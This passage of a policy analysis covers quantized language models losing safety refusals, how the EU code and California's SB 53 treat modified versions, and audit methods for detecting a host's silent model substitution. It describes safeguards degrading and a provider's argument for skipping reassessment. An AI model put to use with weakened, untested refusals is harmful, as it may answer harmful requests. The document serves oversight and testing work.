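The code also allows lighter treatment for a version that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new version's benchmark scores must be no higher, and the provider must know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially. Quantized builds will often meet the benchmark condition because rounding tends to lower scores. If nobody has measured a build's refusals, the provider could argue that it knows of no relevant difference. Published audits have found that quantized models can lose refusals, which is a good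 reason to reject that argument until someone has tested the build.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists assessing whether safeguards are adequate before deployment among the topics the framework covers.

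The phrase "substantially modified" alone doesn't make clear whether quantization counts. Rounding changes nearly every weight but often leaves capability almost the same. The law's definition of a developer also seems to exclude a host or volunteer who only quantizes someone else's model.

Neither law's strictest rules cover the small models in most quantization studies. The European Commission estimates training compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. For 8 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens, that gives

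6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

operations, which is below both thresholds. Researchers have therefore found the clearest losses of refusals in models that these rules don't reach.

### What developers and hosts disclose

Some developers test the low-bit version they release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2 Thinking. Both companies included quantization in post-training, so these examples don't show what developers usually do.

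Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a closed model. If its system card (the developer's report on its tests) omits the precision of the tested copy, readers cannot tell whether the results apply to the version that customers use. Hosted open models raise a similar problem because the host may load a quantized copy of the public weights. A survey of system cards and hosts' model pages would show how many state the precision.

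Customers can try to detect a substitution from a model's replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests this takes:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests that the substitute answers, q is the chance that one of its replies gives it away, and δ is the accepted chance of missing it. Suppose q is 5% and δ is 5%. Detecting a host that always uses the substitute then takes about 60 requests, but 600 if the host uses it for only a tenth of requests. In practice, whether a 4-bit copy can be detected depends on the model and the prompts.

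Such audits can be cheap. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests another detection method on hosted Qwen and Gemma models, reports about $30 in API charges. But *Broken on Arrival* cites a study that found checks based on a model's replies unreliable when the substitute is a quantized copy or answers only some requests. These methods are also designed to identify the model, so they don't show whether it still refuses harmful requests.

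### Who is best placed to test?

The developer is best placed to test official builds because it has the original weights and the safety tests used during training. It can't test every copy that others make, but it can publish prompts, labelled replies and recommended settings so that whoever makes them can run the same comparison. Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks other companies' deployments of one model family, shows that such a shared check is possible.

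A hosting company knows which weights, software and cache format it uses, so it can repeat the comparison whenever one of them changes. It also saves money by running models at lower precision, so customers have reason to ask for the comparison results as well as the stated precision. Volunteers who publish quantized builds may not be able to afford safety testing, but they can record the source model, quantization method and calibration text.

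Downstream users know their own prompts, languages and system instructions, which a general audit may not cover. Someone running an open model locally can compare a quantized build directly with the original model. A customer of a closed service usually can't get the original, so they can only save replies to a fixed set of prompts and run the same prompts again later. A shift in the replies would show that the service had changed, but not whether quantization was the cause.
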